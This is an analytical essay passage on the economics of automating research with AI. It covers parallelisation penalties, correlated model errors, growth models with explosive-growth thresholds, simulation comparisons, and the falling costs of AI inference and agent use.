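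Every task needs some minimum amount of compute, which sets a harder limit. At c = 1, each doubling of training compute halves the inference compute needed per unit of output. After enough doublings, generating a token would take less than one operation, which is impossible. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore assume that beyond some amount of training, a model gets no better at a given task. From then on, doubling the chips only doubles output. They expect increasing returns to last for "some number of doublings". Nobody knows how many, or whether research has a higher limit than routine office work.

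The formula also leaves out prices. It measures output in physical units, such as lines of code, and four times as much code is not necessarily worth four times as much. If the elasticity of demand is 2, buyers will take four times as much code when the price halves, so revenue doubles. If the elasticity is 1, the price must fall to a quarter of its original level to sell that much code, and revenue stays the same. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that falling prices could dampen the gains.

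For research, the weakest part of the argument is probably the assumption that doubling the number of copies doubles the output. That can be true of a system that translates documents, but extra copies of a researcher may make the same discoveries as the others.

### Whether a million copies are a million researchers

A firm that doubles its factories can at least make twice as many of the same goods. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that doubling the number of researchers does not guarantee a similar gain. Ideas are non-rival, so a second copy of a discovery adds almost nothing to the first. Additional researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks.

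Copies of one model may be especially bad at this, because they tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Wen, Qiu and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic observed something similar in 2026 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). They gave nine copies of one Claude model the open research problem of how to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's judgements. On a scale from 0 (no improvement on the weak model) to 1 (as good as a strong model trained on correct answers), two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days by adjusting existing methods, and the nine copies reached 0.97 in five days.

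The copies that did so well each started with a different research direction. When Wen and colleagues left the directions out, the copies soon converged on a few approaches, made slower progress and finished with a lower score. They ran only one team under each condition, so chance could account for some of the gap. But assigning different directions took little effort, and it may not require human insight. In a later study, from August 2026, Anthropic found that starting its agents from human researchers' ideas did not improve their results.

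Copies can also share blind spots, and using models from different companies may not remove them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models are more alike in their errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures what this costs. Nine AI judges assessed 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. With an average correlation r between the judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth

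k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. At the measured r of 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2. A million with the same correlation would be worth less than 2.6.

This calculation applies when many copies answer the same question, for example when they check one another's results. If they work on different problems, their results can add up even when they think alike. The danger for research as a whole is that every copy overlooks the same promising approach.

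The evidence that AI output is narrow is mixed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a study by Jiang and colleagues in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time and seemed to produce only two ideas. Answers from the new paper's own sample of 15 models were repetitive, with 80.5% comparing time to a river. But the rest contained many different comparisons, time was one of the least varied of twelve topics, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety.

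Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, compared AI coding agents with human research teams that had used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran two agents, Codex and Claude Code, 20 times each. Codex's methods varied as much as the human teams' did. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 16 per human team. But both agents were given the question, and copies might be most likely to converge when choosing what to study.

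Sharing AI tools may narrow the range of questions researchers study, even when people choose the questions. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, cite Hao and colleagues' study of natural scientists from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. Scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive to begin with, so the difference in publications probably overstates AI's effect. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite a counterexample. After AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, became available, basic research shifted towards proteins whose shapes had been unknown.

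A few experiments measure how much extra agents help. In *Agensh* (2026), teams of agents had six hours to rebuild an existing program that converts documents between formats. One agent's version passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents reached 51%, and 1,024 agents reached 55%. These figures understate how useful extra agents are, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100% and the last tests are probably the hardest. Speed is a better measure. Eight agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 90-minute check, and 128 agents had done so by the 30-minute check, so 16 times as many agents were about three times as fast. This corresponds to a parallelisation penalty (λ) of about 0.4.

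If λ were 0.4 for research too, a million copies would make discoveries only about 250 times as fast as one copy. At 0.75, one of the values forecasters use for human researchers, they would be about 32,000 times as fast. But rebuilding a known program is different from research, and the timings are rough.

*AIRA_2* (2026), a study of agents that do machine-learning research, fits a formula in which the benefit of extra agents grows roughly with the logarithm of their number, so going from 100 to 1,000 agents adds about as much as going from 10 to 100. Because the formula assumes diminishing returns, its fit is weak evidence that returns diminish in exactly this way. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel instead of one helped on three of four tasks. It brought no gain on the task closest to AI research, which was improving the training of a small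 language model.

Some of the penalty seems to come from how people organise the agents. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, progress flattened as the agents' sessions grew longer, even when the agents could communicate. On one programming task, a team that periodically replaced its sessions with new ones finished 15% ahead of agents that simply worked in parallel. Trammell expects copies to be easier to coordinate than people, since a new instance can start with everything the others know, without years of education. Developers could also train copies to differ, and in time make them more varied than a human team.

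Copying also allows every copy to be of the best researcher. Trammell and Korinek cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that researchers' average ability fell as a larger share of people went into research. Allowing for this raises the estimate of λ/β from about one third to three fifths. A developer can also use extra chips to build one larger system instead of running more copies. Human researchers can't merge their brains, so a λ estimated from human history may be too low for AI.

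Even so, Trammell doubts that any fixed λ can describe very large numbers of researchers, because it implies that enough of them could make technology advance at any speed. Some experiments have steps that must wait for earlier ones, and more chips cannot shorten that sequence. He proposes that a field can use only a limited amount of research effort at any time, and that better tools gradually raise this limit. Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises, but if it rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard forecasts still hold. If it rises more slowly, progress speeds up less and may not keep accelerating.

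### Why buyers pay more than the cost of copying

A non-rival good can still be expensive. The developer of a closed model can keep everyone else from running it, and has to recover the cost of training. Suppose training costs $1 billion and an instance costs $5 an hour to run. A developer that sells 100 million hours has to charge $15 an hour to break even, and one that sells a billion hours has to charge $6. At $5 an hour, buyers would use the model whenever its work was worth more than the chips and power it used, but the developer, like Romer's disk-drive firm, would never recover its fixed cost.

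The train-once formula gives a rough estimate of the mark-up needed. For a fixed amount of compute, I × T^c is greatest when inference gets a share of 1/(1 + c). At c = 1 the developer spends half its compute on running the model, so the break-even price is twice the running cost, and giving the weights away would at most halve the price. Salaries, failed experiments and profit are left out of this calculation and would raise the mark-up. However, Villalobos and Atkinson observe that the lifetime cost of running a model often greatly exceeds the cost of training it, in which case the necessary mark-up is smaller.

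Competition limits what developers can charge. Anyone with suitable chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so rival sellers should push its price down towards the cost of running it. Developers of closed models can then charge more only to the extent that their models are better. Competition, better chips and more efficient models have all helped lower prices, but each instance still costs money to run. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects open weights to matter somewhat less if running a model takes much more compute.

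Low prices help buyers but weaken the incentive to invent. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, an innovator has a monopoly until the next innovation displaces it, and AI makes that innovation arrive sooner. Automating a few research tasks encourages firms to try more radical ideas. But under some conditions, automation past a certain point shortens the monopoly so much that firms turn to safer, incremental work. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Aghion and colleagues in which partly automating research slows growth. In that model, innovation has two stages, and AI speeds up only one, which shortens the monopoly that rewards work on the other.

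Competition between closed developers also wastes some of the benefit of non-rival weights, because each company has to train its own model. At c = 1, two companies that each use one unit of compute for training and one for inference produce 2 units of output in total. A single company with all the compute would produce 4, and could use its higher output per chip to undercut smaller rivals. If one of the two companies published its weights, the other could run the same model and put its own training compute to better use, but the company that paid for the training would have nothing exclusive left to sell.

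## Growth when research workers can be manufactured

A country that wants more human researchers has to move people out of other work or wait for its population to grow. In the semi-endogenous account, this is why population growth sets the long-run pace of technology. An AI research worker needs only chips, power and a copy of the weights, and a firm can buy more of all of these. The effect on growth depends on whether the supply of AI workers rises once, keeps rising at a steady rate, or rises with the output that the workers help to produce. All three cases follow from the idea production function:

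growth rate of technology = L^λ × A^(−β)

L now includes AI research workers as well as people. Unless stated otherwise, the examples use λ = 1 and β = 3.1, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole US economy.

### One jump, or a steady rise

Suppose technology grows by 1% a year. A developer then supplies nine AI research workers for every human one, and the ratio stays at nine to one. Research effort has risen tenfold, so growth jumps to 10% a year. Growth then falls, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner.

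| Years after the jump | Growth of technology per year | Technology compared with no jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0 times |
| 5 | 4.4% | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 2.9% | 1.5 times |
| 20 | 1.9% | 1.7 times |
| 50 | 1.2% | 2.0 times |
| Long run | 1% | 2.1 times |

Growth returns to 1% once A^β has risen by the same extra factor as L^λ. This happens when technology is 10^(1/3.1), or about 2.1, times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. The figure is almost the same with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. Half of the extra growth disappears within about three years, but the lead in technology remains. Economists would call this a level effect, though a very large one. If the number of AI workers stayed constant, instead of their ratio to people, human researchers would eventually outnumber them and the lead would slowly fade too.

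A steady rise in the number of AI workers produces a growth effect. Each doubling of research effort supports a 25% improvement in technology, since 2^(1/3.1) is 1.25. If research effort doubles every ten years, technology grows by 2.3% a year for as long as the doubling continues. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. If research effort doubled that often, technology would grow by about 31% a year.

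If the number of AI workers grows faster than the economy, either each one gets cheaper or they take a growing share of spending. That share can rise at first, because information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of US output, but it can't rise forever. Cheaper AI workers would have to come from better chips and software, which also depend on research. Anyone forecasting more than a few years ahead therefore has to explain where the supply of AI workers comes from.

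### When output pays for the researchers

The simplest explanation is that the economy reinvests part of its output in AI workers. Suppose machines can do all research, but producing goods and services still needs people. With the number of people constant, output depends on technology and on the stock of machines, K, which includes chips:

output = A × K^α

Here α is capital's share of income, about 0.4, which leaves labour's share, 1 − α, at about 0.6. If people save a constant share of income, the stock of machines stays roughly proportional to output. Putting K in place of output gives K = A × K^α, so K^(1−α) = A, and therefore

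K = A^(1/(1−α))

With labour's share at 0.6, the exponent is 1.67. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1% directly, and by 1.67% once the extra saving has paid for more machines. If a constant share of the machines does research, research effort also rises by 1.67%. The idea production function becomes

growth rate of technology = A^(λ/(1−α)) × A^(−β)

Growth speeds up as technology advances if the positive exponent is larger than the negative one:

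λ/(1−α) > β

For the economy as a whole, the left side is 1.67 and the right side is 3.1, so automating research alone does not make growth accelerate. The same test applied to the old loop between ideas and people, in which a 1% improvement had to support a population increase of more than 3.1%.

Even so, the feedback slows the decline in growth by lowering the effective β from 3.1 to 1.43. Without population growth, technology would grow at 37% of its earlier rate once it had doubled, compared with 12% if the number of researchers were constant.

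The result is less secure than the gap between 1.67 and 3.1 suggests. Ekerdt and Wu estimate λ/β at three fifths after allowing for the falling average ability of human researchers. Dividing that by labour's share gives exactly 1, the border between growth that fades and growth that accelerates. Trammell and Korinek also mention that β may be lower for large AI systems if ideas get harder to find partly because a human brain can consider only a few existing ideas at once. On the other hand, research may need information that comes only from making and using things, in which case a large population of "virtual Einsteins" would have to wait for the rest of the economy to supply it.

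### The models behind the condition

Economists were studying machine workers long before current AI systems. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that in a 2001 model by Robin Hanson, growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computers improve, which Hanson put at 40%. The best-known form of the condition for explosive growth comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Their model allows for machines doing only some of the research. If machines do half the research tasks, the left side of the condition is half as large.

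The derivation above takes a shortcut by assuming that the stock of machines keeps pace with output, which may not hold when growth is accelerating. A full proof has to follow machines and ideas separately. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, reports that the proof in the 2019 chapter contained an error, which Trammell found and corrected. Jones then gave the problem to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which produced a shorter proof. It rescales machines and ideas so that neither faces diminishing returns to itself, which leaves two quantities that each drive the growth of the other. The strength of the loop, or "loop gain", is the product of two responses:

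loop gain = (response of machines to ideas) × (response of ideas to machines)

With labour's share at 0.6 and all research automated, the two factors in the loop gain are 1.67 and 1 ÷ 3.1, which multiply to 0.54. Because this gain is below 1, each trip around the loop adds less than the one before. If the gain were exactly 1, growth would settle at a constant rate. If it were above 1, output in the model would reach infinity at a finite date (a singularity). Wear and tear on the machines does not change the threshold of 1.

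Aghion, Jones and Jones also explained how growth could stay modest even if nearly all tasks were automated. If a few essential tasks are hard to improve, they limit overall growth.

Davidson used the same reasoning to explain why growth accelerated until the demographic transition and then steadied. AI that replaced workers would make labour grow with output again. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI.

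Erdil and Besiroglu let machines take over production as well as research. Their condition for accelerating growth is the same inequality rearranged:

λ/β + α > 1

They take λ/β to be 0.32, so α has to exceed 0.68, which means labour's share has to fall below 0.32. If that share starts at 0.6 and all research is automated, machines would need to take over almost half of the production work that people now do.

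Their next argument needs no research at all. Suppose technology stands still, and each AI system replaces one average worker. If the economy saves a share s of its output, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth exceeds 30% a year when

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000 per worker. The paper's estimate of the actual cost is also about $15,000, so the economy in this example only just reaches explosive growth. The estimate assumes that a dollar's worth of computing hardware performs 2 × 10^18 operations a year and that an AI worker needs about 3 × 10^22 a year, which is one published estimate of what a human brain performs. If an AI worker cost ten times as much, growth under the paper's formula would fall to about 6% a year before depreciation. The $15,000 estimate covers only computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth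 from AI*, a summary of the paper, adds that robot bodies would cost an unknown amount more and that heavy demand could push up the price of chips.

Growth might also exceed 30% for a short time if AI took over a large share of tasks in less than ten years, even if some work still needed people.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They count growth as explosive only when world output exceeds its previous maximum by 30% within a year, so a rapid recovery from a disaster would not qualify. They warn against high confidence in their estimate because they apply growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

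### Four loops instead of one

A single β for the whole economy hides large differences between fields. The difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly for chips than for research in general. Better chips and software also directly increase the number of AI workers that a given budget can run. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which research in one field helps research in the others.

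In a simple version of the model, the number of AI workers depends on how much the economy spends on chips, how much computing each dollar buys, and how efficiently software uses it. Let s, h, r and p be the shares of human work that AI takes over in software research, hardware research, all other research, and the production of goods and services. With λ at 1, growth becomes explosive if

s/β(software) + h/β(hardware) + r/((1−α) × β(other)) + p > 1

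Each term measures how many more AI workers the economy eventually gets, through one loop, from a 1% increase in their number. With β at about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for other research, and labour's share at 0.6, the condition is

s + 5h + 0.54r + p > 1

| Work that AI does | How it leads to more AI workers | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | Each chip can run more of them | s |
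| Hardware research | Each dollar buys more computing | 5h |
| Other research | Better technology raises output, which pays for chips | 0.54r |
| Production | AI workers add to output directly, which pays for chips | p |

The coefficient for hardware is large because β is low. If AI does a tenth of hardware research, adding 1% more AI workers raises research effort by 0.1%. With β at 0.2, this eventually makes chips 0.5% better, so the same spending can pay for 0.5% more AI workers. In other research, the same 0.1% of extra effort improves technology by only 0.03%. That raises output, and so spending on chips, by about 0.05%.

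The production term has a coefficient of 1 because two effects cancel. If AI does a tenth of production work, adding 1% more AI workers directly raises output by 0.06%, since labour accounts for 0.6 of output. The extra output then funds more machines, which raises the total gain to 0.1%.

Adding the terms gives the amount of automation needed for explosive growth:

| Where AI takes over work | Share of tasks needed |
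|---|---|
| Everywhere equally | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | 100% only just reaches the threshold |
| Other research only | 100% is not enough |

The last row repeats the earlier result for the whole economy, since 0.54 is 1.67 divided by 3.1. Automating all production but no research would also bring the total to exactly 1. This is the economy in which machines build machines, and it grows at a constant rate if technology does not improve.

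Growth rises steeply as the total approaches 1. If each extra AI worker leads to half of another, that half leads to a quarter, and so on, and the final increase is twice the initial one. If each leads to nine tenths of another, it is ten times the initial one. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, calculate that automating 8% of tasks everywhere would be enough to double the economy's steady growth rate. So an economy somewhat short of the explosive threshold could still grow much faster than today's.

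### How much the thresholds depend on chips

At 13% automation everywhere, hardware research supplies about two thirds of the total, although it employs only a small fraction of the workforce. Automating a given share of hardware research counts for five times as much as automating the same share of production, and about nine times as much as automating the same share of other research. (In their column, Davidson and colleagues put the ratio for production at about ten.)

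The calculation therefore depends most on the low β for hardware. Trammell and Korinek point out that the estimate assumes research outside the chip industry contributed nothing to the industry's progress. If advances in chemistry, optics or software also helped, the industry's own researchers achieved less than the estimate implies, and β is higher. With β at 1 for hardware, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 28%. Without the hardware loop, it would be 39%.

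The thresholds also rest on an assumed elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which lets plentiful AI work partly make up for scarce human work. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out bottlenecks, which they consider important to the economics of AI. If the remaining human tasks hold back output, each additional AI worker adds less than the one before, and a loop that starts above the threshold can weaken until it falls below. They find that growth can still become explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. An economy could therefore pass 13% without any sudden change, so the figure is better read as a measure of how strong the loops are before bottlenecks appear than as a marker of when growth will take off.

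### From a threshold to a date

Passing the threshold doesn't mean that anything dramatic happens soon. Suppose the growth rate of technology rises by ε% for every 1% that technology improves. If growth starts at a rate g, the model reaches infinity after 1 ÷ (ε × g) years:

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth starts at 2% a year | 500 years | about 150 years |
| Growth starts at 100% a year | 10 years | about 3 years |

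Ordinary productivity growth belongs in the upper row, while AI software has improved much faster and is closer to the lower row. Davidson and colleagues therefore get very different dates for runaway growth from models that all count as explosive. They write that runaway growth may take many decades to arrive when a model is close to the threshold.

Their fastest published case is a simulation that leads to a singularity within six years. They calibrated it to recent trends in AI progress and assumed that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in every other sector. By the simple condition above, software contributes 1, hardware 0.25 and everything else about 0.08, for a total of 1.33. Software research alone would only reach the threshold, and the small amount of automation elsewhere pushes the total above it. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks, and they call it a back-of-the-envelope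 calculation. It shows that the loops could act quickly if little stood in their way, but it is not a forecast that they will.

Equations of this kind also leave out the time each loop takes, such as the wait for factories to make newly designed chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from Forethought, shows why such delays matter. If every loop takes two years, only ten fit into twenty years, and ten finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. A singularity requires the loops to become ever shorter, with no lower limit. Erdil and Besiroglu found that investment delays of a few years only slightly reduced growth in their model, but they were testing whether growth could stay above 30% a year, a much weaker requirement than a singularity. Delays could therefore rule out a singularity and still leave growth extremely fast.

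The same essay describes a kind of growth that economists' usual equations can't produce. If capability, A, improves at a rate proportional to A × log A, its growth keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity in finite time. The usual equations raise A to a fixed power, so any acceleration in them ends in a singularity. The essay describes this intermediate kind of growth as possible only under narrow conditions in the simplest equations, but under much broader ones once each round of the feedback loop takes time.

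Infinite output is impossible, and Davidson lists this among the objections to the whole approach. The usual reply is that nobody who uses these models expects them to hold right up to the date when they predict infinite output. Exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish well until the food runs out, and an accelerating curve could likewise fit well for a time and then flatten. This is a fair defence, but it means the models can't predict how far growth would go, because whatever stops it lies outside the equations.

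### The knife-edge objection

Economists distrust "knife-edge" results, which hold only if a parameter has one exact value. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, criticizes both Davidson's report and Erdil and Besiroglu's paper on these grounds, arguing that the forecast of explosive growth comes from the choice of an exponent. In the simplest model of an automated economy, output depends on capital raised to that exponent. If the exponent is exactly 1, growth is constant. If it is slightly less, growth eventually dies away without new technology, and if it is slightly more, output reaches infinity.

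Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the exponent on capital can be well below 1, because better technology adds to the returns. Any exponent above 0.68 meets their condition, a range too wide to be a knife-edge. If anything, the knife-edge objection applies better to constant growth, which in these models requires the opposing forces to be exactly equal.

Nor would growth return to normal if the exponent were a little too low. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines do all the work but land and other natural resources, in fixed supply, receive 5% of income. Capital's exponent is then 0.95. The long-run growth rate of output is the growth rate of technology divided by 1 minus this exponent:

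| Capital's exponent | Growth of output when technology grows by 1% a year |
|---|---|
| 0.33 (before automation) | 1.5% |
| 0.95 (after full automation) | 20% |

Growth in this economy does not accelerate forever, but an economy that grows by 20% a year doubles in less than four years.

The objection is much stronger against forecasts that rely only on software research. In those forecasts the total is almost exactly 1, so growth would be explosive if β for software were 0.9 but would fade if it were 1.1. No existing estimate is precise enough to distinguish between these values.

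The Foundation for American Innovation also disputes the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu take from Bloom and colleagues. It expects the return on research to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major breakthrough. The essay bases this on an analogy with migrant labour in Qatar, where a nearly unlimited supply of workers keeps the value of each additional one low. The comparison is weak because a useful discovery benefits everyone, while most of the migrants' work serves only the people it is done for. But the worry is reasonable, since research effort has risen only gradually in the past and the 0.32 may not hold for a sudden increase.

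Trammell proposes that there is a limit to how much research effort a field can use at once. If this limit rises faster than technology improves, but more slowly than the supply of AI researchers, progress still accelerates, but later than the standard models predict. The essay does not consider this intermediate outcome. Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period.

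The essay also argues that a firm may have increasing returns when the whole economy does not. A pizzeria that keeps getting more productive will eventually run out of people who want more pizza, and new ideas about pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers. This argument resembles the second-wave theory of product variety and has the same limitation, because AI research workers could switch to improving hamburgers if customers tired of pizza.

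The two sides disagree less about the direction of change than the word "explosive" suggests. The essay predicts that AI will speed up growth for a time, possibly quite dramatically, before growth settles at a higher steady rate. It describes lasting growth of 30% a year as hard to imagine.

### AI as a tool or as a worker

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, simulates what these mechanisms might do over twenty years. It compares two imaginary economies that start from the same position in 2025. In "Tool World", AI only makes human researchers more productive. In "Agent World", AI agents can do production and research on their own, and firms can create more of them by buying compute.

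Sytsma ran each economy 1,000 times up to 2045, with different random values for the uncertain assumptions. The most important ranges were:

| Assumption | Range |
|---|---|
| Gain in a human researcher's output from AI tools | 10% to 90% |
| Production workers that one agent equals | 1 to 10 |
| Human researchers that one agent equals | 1 to 20 |
| Share of output spent on new compute | 0.3% to 10% |
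| Agents that one unit of compute can run | 0.00001 to 0.01 |

In the model, the price of compute falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can also rise faster than the stock of compute as the price falls. This represents agents helping to create more agents.

| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
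|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's output in 2045 is 3.55 times that of Tool World. Much of this gap comes from a few extreme runs, in some of which Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude richer. At the median growth rates, Agent World would still be about 65% richer after twenty years. In 2% of the runs, Tool World grows slightly faster because Agent World has few agents and they are not very productive.

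The comparison partly assumes its result, because Sytsma defines Tool World as an economy in which the number of people limits growth and Agent World as one in which agents are perfect substitutes for people. Agent World also has no accidents, costly transitions or political resistance, and the model has no explicit limit on energy. The model also assumes that ideas get harder to find much more slowly than Bloom and colleagues estimate for the whole economy. The exponent that governs this is 0.45. Sytsma's text and equation do not quite agree on how it enters, but every reading implies a β far below Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 3.1. Sytsma presents the two worlds as extremes and expects reality to fall between them.

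In many of the Agent World runs, there are still too few agents by 2045 to have much effect, so average growth is lower than one might expect in an economy where machines can do all work. Such an economy is above the threshold for explosive growth once agents greatly outnumber people, but the threshold describes only where the economy is heading. The two economies typically take 10 to 15 years to diverge clearly.

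The fastest growth came in runs where agents made up at least 90% of researchers. By 2045, these economies were growing more than 30 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, while those where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers gained very little. Sytsma infers from this that partial adoption would capture only a fraction of the benefit. The evidence for this is weak, because the runs with the most AI researchers also tend to have the cheapest agents, and cheap agents raise production as well. A government that replaced its remaining human researchers would not necessarily get the same jump in growth.

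Sytsma also estimates that Tool World's greater safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual output to make up for its lower output up to 2045, depending on how strongly society dislikes risk. That is small compared with the damage from a global catastrophe, but the estimate leaves out later decades, when the difference in output could be much larger.

The number of agents that a unit of compute can run explained more of the gap between the two worlds than any other uncertain assumption. The share of output spent on compute and the agents' productivity in research also mattered a good deal. Sytsma's range for the number of agents per unit of compute spans a factor of a thousand and rests on estimates of how much computing a human brain does. Measuring how much compute AI research workers use could narrow that range considerably.

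## What one more AI research worker costs

In Sytsma's simulation, the gap between the two economies depended most on how many agents a unit of compute can run. Prices and usage records now give some evidence on this. The cost of a task that earlier AI systems could already do falls several-fold every year, but the cost of using the best available system may not fall at all, because people keep switching to newer models and giving them longer tasks.

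### The falling price of a fixed capability

In March 2023, a million tokens from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, cost $37.50. By February 2025, a Google model that scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on a general-knowledge test cost $0.18 per million. These prices come from an Epoch AI dataset that tracked the cost of matching older models' scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 a year.

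The price of a token has since become a poor guide to the cost of a task, because newer models can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the full cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. In April 2025, for example, one model needed about 43 million output tokens to get 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, a newer model needed about 5 million, but each token cost about three times as much. The total cost therefore fell only by a factor of three, or about five over a full year at the same rate.

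Developers have lowered these costs by training small models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones (distillation), writing more efficient software to run the models, and training models to reason more briefly. Better chips account for a smaller part. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown about 49% a year since 2023. If costs fall fivefold in a year, chips account for a factor of about 1.5 and everything else for a factor of about 3.4. Most of the saving therefore comes from better weights and software, which are non-rival, meaning that one user's use doesn't reduce what is available to others.

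Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can perfectly reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model, but at first costs $50,000 to do so. The table extends this example to both ends of the estimated range.

| Yearly fall in cost | At first | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | $50,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $400 |
| Tenfold | $50,000 | $5,000 | $500 | $50 |

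Costs may not keep falling at this rate. A model below some minimum size probably can't be a good general agent, however well its developer trains it. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so the measured declines may overstate how much costs have fallen for a research team in practice.

List prices show a slower decline. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculates that token prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, or fall by 47% and 36% a year. These figures are compatible with Epoch AI's because the models in each class also improve. A user who always buys from the middle class gets part of the progress as a lower price and the rest as a better model.

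### What OpenAI's researchers use

The best evidence about spending on the newest models comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which reports how much the company's own research staff use coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The agents' total running time was shorter than the staff's total working time until June, but by mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

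The dollar figures value the tokens at the API prices OpenAI charges outside customers. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, since those prices normally include a mark-up. The figures cover the agents' inference but not the chips that run the experiments they launch. "Researcher" means any member of the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

None of these figures measures how much research the agents got done. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, in which an agent might do a week of a person's work or pursue a dead end. People also directed much of the work. Over the previous six months, they had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI expects research progress to grow more slowly than these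 measures of activity.

Dividing $600 by 3.1 would not give the price of an agent-workday, because $600 is a median and 3.1 is a ratio of totals. But the figures do imply a minimum. The top tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day each, and the next four tenths at least $600, so the average is at least

0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940

If both figures cover the same people and days, an agent-workday costs at least $303 at API prices, or about $38 an hour. The average is probably much higher, because many researchers between the median and the 90th percentile must use far more than $600.

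Usage is also growing fast. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) fitted trend lines whose slope could change partway through the period, and found that the value of the researchers' usage had recently been doubling about every month. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported usage of up to $23,000 a day among OpenAI's top researchers. Monthly doubling cannot last long, because it would take the median from $600 a day to about $2.5 million within a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles only every nine months.

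Spending can grow this way even as the price of any given capability falls, because researchers now run more agents at once and give them harder work. The growth is weaker evidence of what the agents are worth, because OpenAI supplies its own inference while most companies have to pay list prices. ITPro reports that businesses worldwide face rising AI costs.

For comparison, the human engineers in one widely used test of AI agents cost about $120 an hour. Adding a quarter for payroll taxes, benefits and equipment gives $150 an hour, or $300,000 for a year of 250 eight-hour workdays. A leading AI company may pay much more, so the table also includes a researcher who costs $1 million a year.

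| Researcher's agent use | Per day | Per year | Compared with a $300,000 researcher | Compared with a $1 million researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $600 | $150,000 | 50% | 15% |
| 90th percentile | $7,000 | $1.75 million | 583% | 175% |

The median researcher's agents cost much less than the researcher does, but at the 90th percentile the agents cost more, even if the researcher earns a very high salary.

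### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

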